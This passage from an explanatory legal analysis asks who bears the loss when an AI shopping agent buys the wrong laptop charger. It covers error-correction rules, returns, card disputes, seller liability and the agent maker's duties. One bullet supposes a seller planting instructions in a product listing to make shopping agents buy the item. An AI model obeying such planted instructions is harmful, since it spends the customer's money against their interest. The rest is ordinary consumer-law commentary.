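The 1999 model law's rule for mistakes probably doesn't help here. It lets a person undo an error made in dealing with another party's electronic agent if that agent gave no chance to prevent or correct it. The person must also report the error promptly, return the goods and not have benefited from them. A shop's final "place your order" page usually provides a chance to correct errors. But here the customer's own agent made the error and clicked through that page without the customer seeing it, so it is an open question whether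 the customer had that chance.

Before the sale, the customer can reject the charger if the Assistant shows it and waits for approval, and Amazon can block the agent or decline the order. Afterwards, the customer's most useful right is probably an ordinary return, which depends on the shop's policy and not on who chose the charger. Disputing the payment would be harder because federal protection against unauthorised credit card use covers use by another person without the cardholder's authority, and here the cardholder deliberately gave a program access.

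If the customer can't return the charger, who bears the $27 loss depends on why the Assistant chose it:

- If the listing wrongly said that the charger fitted the laptop, the seller should bear the loss. A false listing doesn't become acceptable because software read it, just as Air Canada was responsible for its chatbot's false answer.
- If the seller had planted instructions in the listing to make agents buy the product, the customer would have a strong claim of deception but might struggle to prove it.
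- If the listing was accurate and the Assistant misread it, the customer has no claim against the seller for misdescription and would have to look to Perplexity.

A customer's claim against Perplexity would depend on their contract and on consumer and product liability law, none of which the appeals court addressed. Baker McKenzie's *United States Legal Accountability for AI Agents* (2026) reports that a California statute stops defendants from arguing that an AI caused the harm autonomously, so Perplexity could not easily blame the software. But the customer would still have to show that Perplexity owed a duty and broke it. A company's terms may also make the user responsible for the agent's decision, as Instinct's do by authorising binding agreements.

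Few people would go to court over $27, so the customer would probably bear any loss that a return didn't cover. The same mistake with a non-refundable flight could cost hundreds of dollars. The airline would have a good argument for keeping the money, and the traveller might have no clear claim against the company that made the agent.
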